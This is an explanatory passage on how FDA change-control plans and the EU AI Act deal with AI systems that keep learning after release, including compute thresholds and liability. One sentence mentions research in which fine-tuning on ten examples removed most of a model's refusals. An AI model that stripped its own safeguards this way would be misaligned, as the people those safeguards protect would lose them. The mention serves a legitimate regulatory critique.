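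Suppose a company sells software that looks for cancer in photographs of adults' skin. It plans to retrain the software every six months on new photographs, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the cancers in an independent test set from several clinics, with no more false alarms than the original. A version that passes can go straight to users. Extending the software to children would probably need a new submission, because the FDA considers most changes to a device's approved uses hard to judge in advance.

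The size of the test set matters as much as the pass mark. If the new version finds 96% of 500 cancers, its true detection rate could still be below 95%. With about 1,000 cancers, the same score would rule that out with 95% confidence.

The guidance covers both automatic updates, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning", and updates that people review. It allows for updates at any frequency, from yearly to continuous, and for changes that differ between hospitals or patients if the manufacturer justifies them in the plan. However, the FDA promises only to consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates. It also recommends that any plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

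If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or stop its sale. The FDA's guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Makers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the law requires the maker to compare the new device with a fixed reference, the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. A changed version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This prevents a series of unreviewed updates from gradually lowering the standard for new devices.

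The procedure still relies heavily on the manufacturer. The FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of each change again when it is made under a plan, so a weak protocol could allow a poor update. The procedure is better suited to devices whose results doctors can later confirm, such as a cancer diagnosis, than to products whose success depends on users' opinions.

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers did not use a plan. IntuitionLabs, a commercial source, cites the consultancy Innolitics' figure that 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025. Another IntuitionLabs report counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices as of 5 September 2026. Applying the 10.2%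 share to that whole list would overestimate the number of plans, because many of the listed devices are older than the procedure. A device with an authorised plan does not necessarily update itself, since the plan may require people to approve every change.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit and education, as well as safety components in some regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Three provisions of the Act cover later changes to the system.

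| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Article 3(23) | A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose |
| Article 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a learning system and its performance do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them |
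| Article 15(4) | Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address such feedback loops |

Suppose a hiring tool learns each month from the performance of a company's hires. The company rarely hires applicants with low scores, so the tool gets little evidence that a low score was wrong. To address this feedback loop under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, the provider could have recruiters assess a random sample of low-scoring applicants without seeing their scores.

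The provider could also document the monthly updates in advance, with limits on the tool's error rate and on differences between groups of applicants. Updates within those limits would not need a new assessment. Using the tool to decide whom to dismiss probably would need one, because that would change its purpose. A general statement that the system will learn from its users is unlikely to be enough, because Article 43(4) refers to the system's performance as well as to the changes.

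These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The exemption for planned learning is therefore untested, and nobody knows how precise a provider's description will have to be.

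The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers must document their models. If a model poses systemic risk, they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

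In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats further development by the original provider, before or after release, as part of the same model's life, so an update does not create a new model or end the provider's duties. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should also update their safety reports when changes undermine the earlier conclusions, and normally every six months for their most capable models. A system that produced a checkpoint every five hours would produce about 880 in six months, so the duty to report important changes sooner matters more than the regular date.

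The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion to pass that threshold. An update on 10 million tokens uses one 500,000th of that amount. This rule spares small companies from duties designed for large developers, but computation is a poor guide to safety here, since Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with only ten examples.

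### How far the laws assume a fixed model

Wilf-Townsend argues in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that some AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. He cites the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that select models by the amount of computation used to train them. If a model gains abilities from its users, he writes, that amount becomes a less reliable sign of what the model can do, and an audit before release becomes less informative.

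The provisions on high-risk systems and medical devices show that lawmakers anticipated learning after release. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change, and both procedures already do this for the products they cover. But they work only for changes that someone can describe and test in advance. For example, a manufacturer can set a pass mark for finding skin cancer, but the developer of a general assistant cannot list everything that millions of users might teach it. An open-ended plan would give regulators little to assess.

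His criticism of computation thresholds is stronger. The Act's preamble describes the computation total as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", so it is unclear how learning after deployment would count. Even if every later update counted, one that used little computation could add a dangerous skill, and saved text can change an agent's behaviour without any training. The Commission can still use the threshold to identify the companies with the largest models, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

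Liability is harder to settle. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The original developer took effective precautions, a software company adapted the model for insurers, and the agent knew little about AI. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. This rule fits a company that deliberately retrains a model, but it is much less clear that the agent "made" a modification by using the tool as intended, and the agent could hardly carry out a conformity assessment. There is a good case for holding the software company responsible, because it decided that the tool would learn from its users and is better able to test the results. But testing might require it to monitor each customer's copy, and Wilf-Townsend warns that doing so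 continuously could threaten users' privacy.
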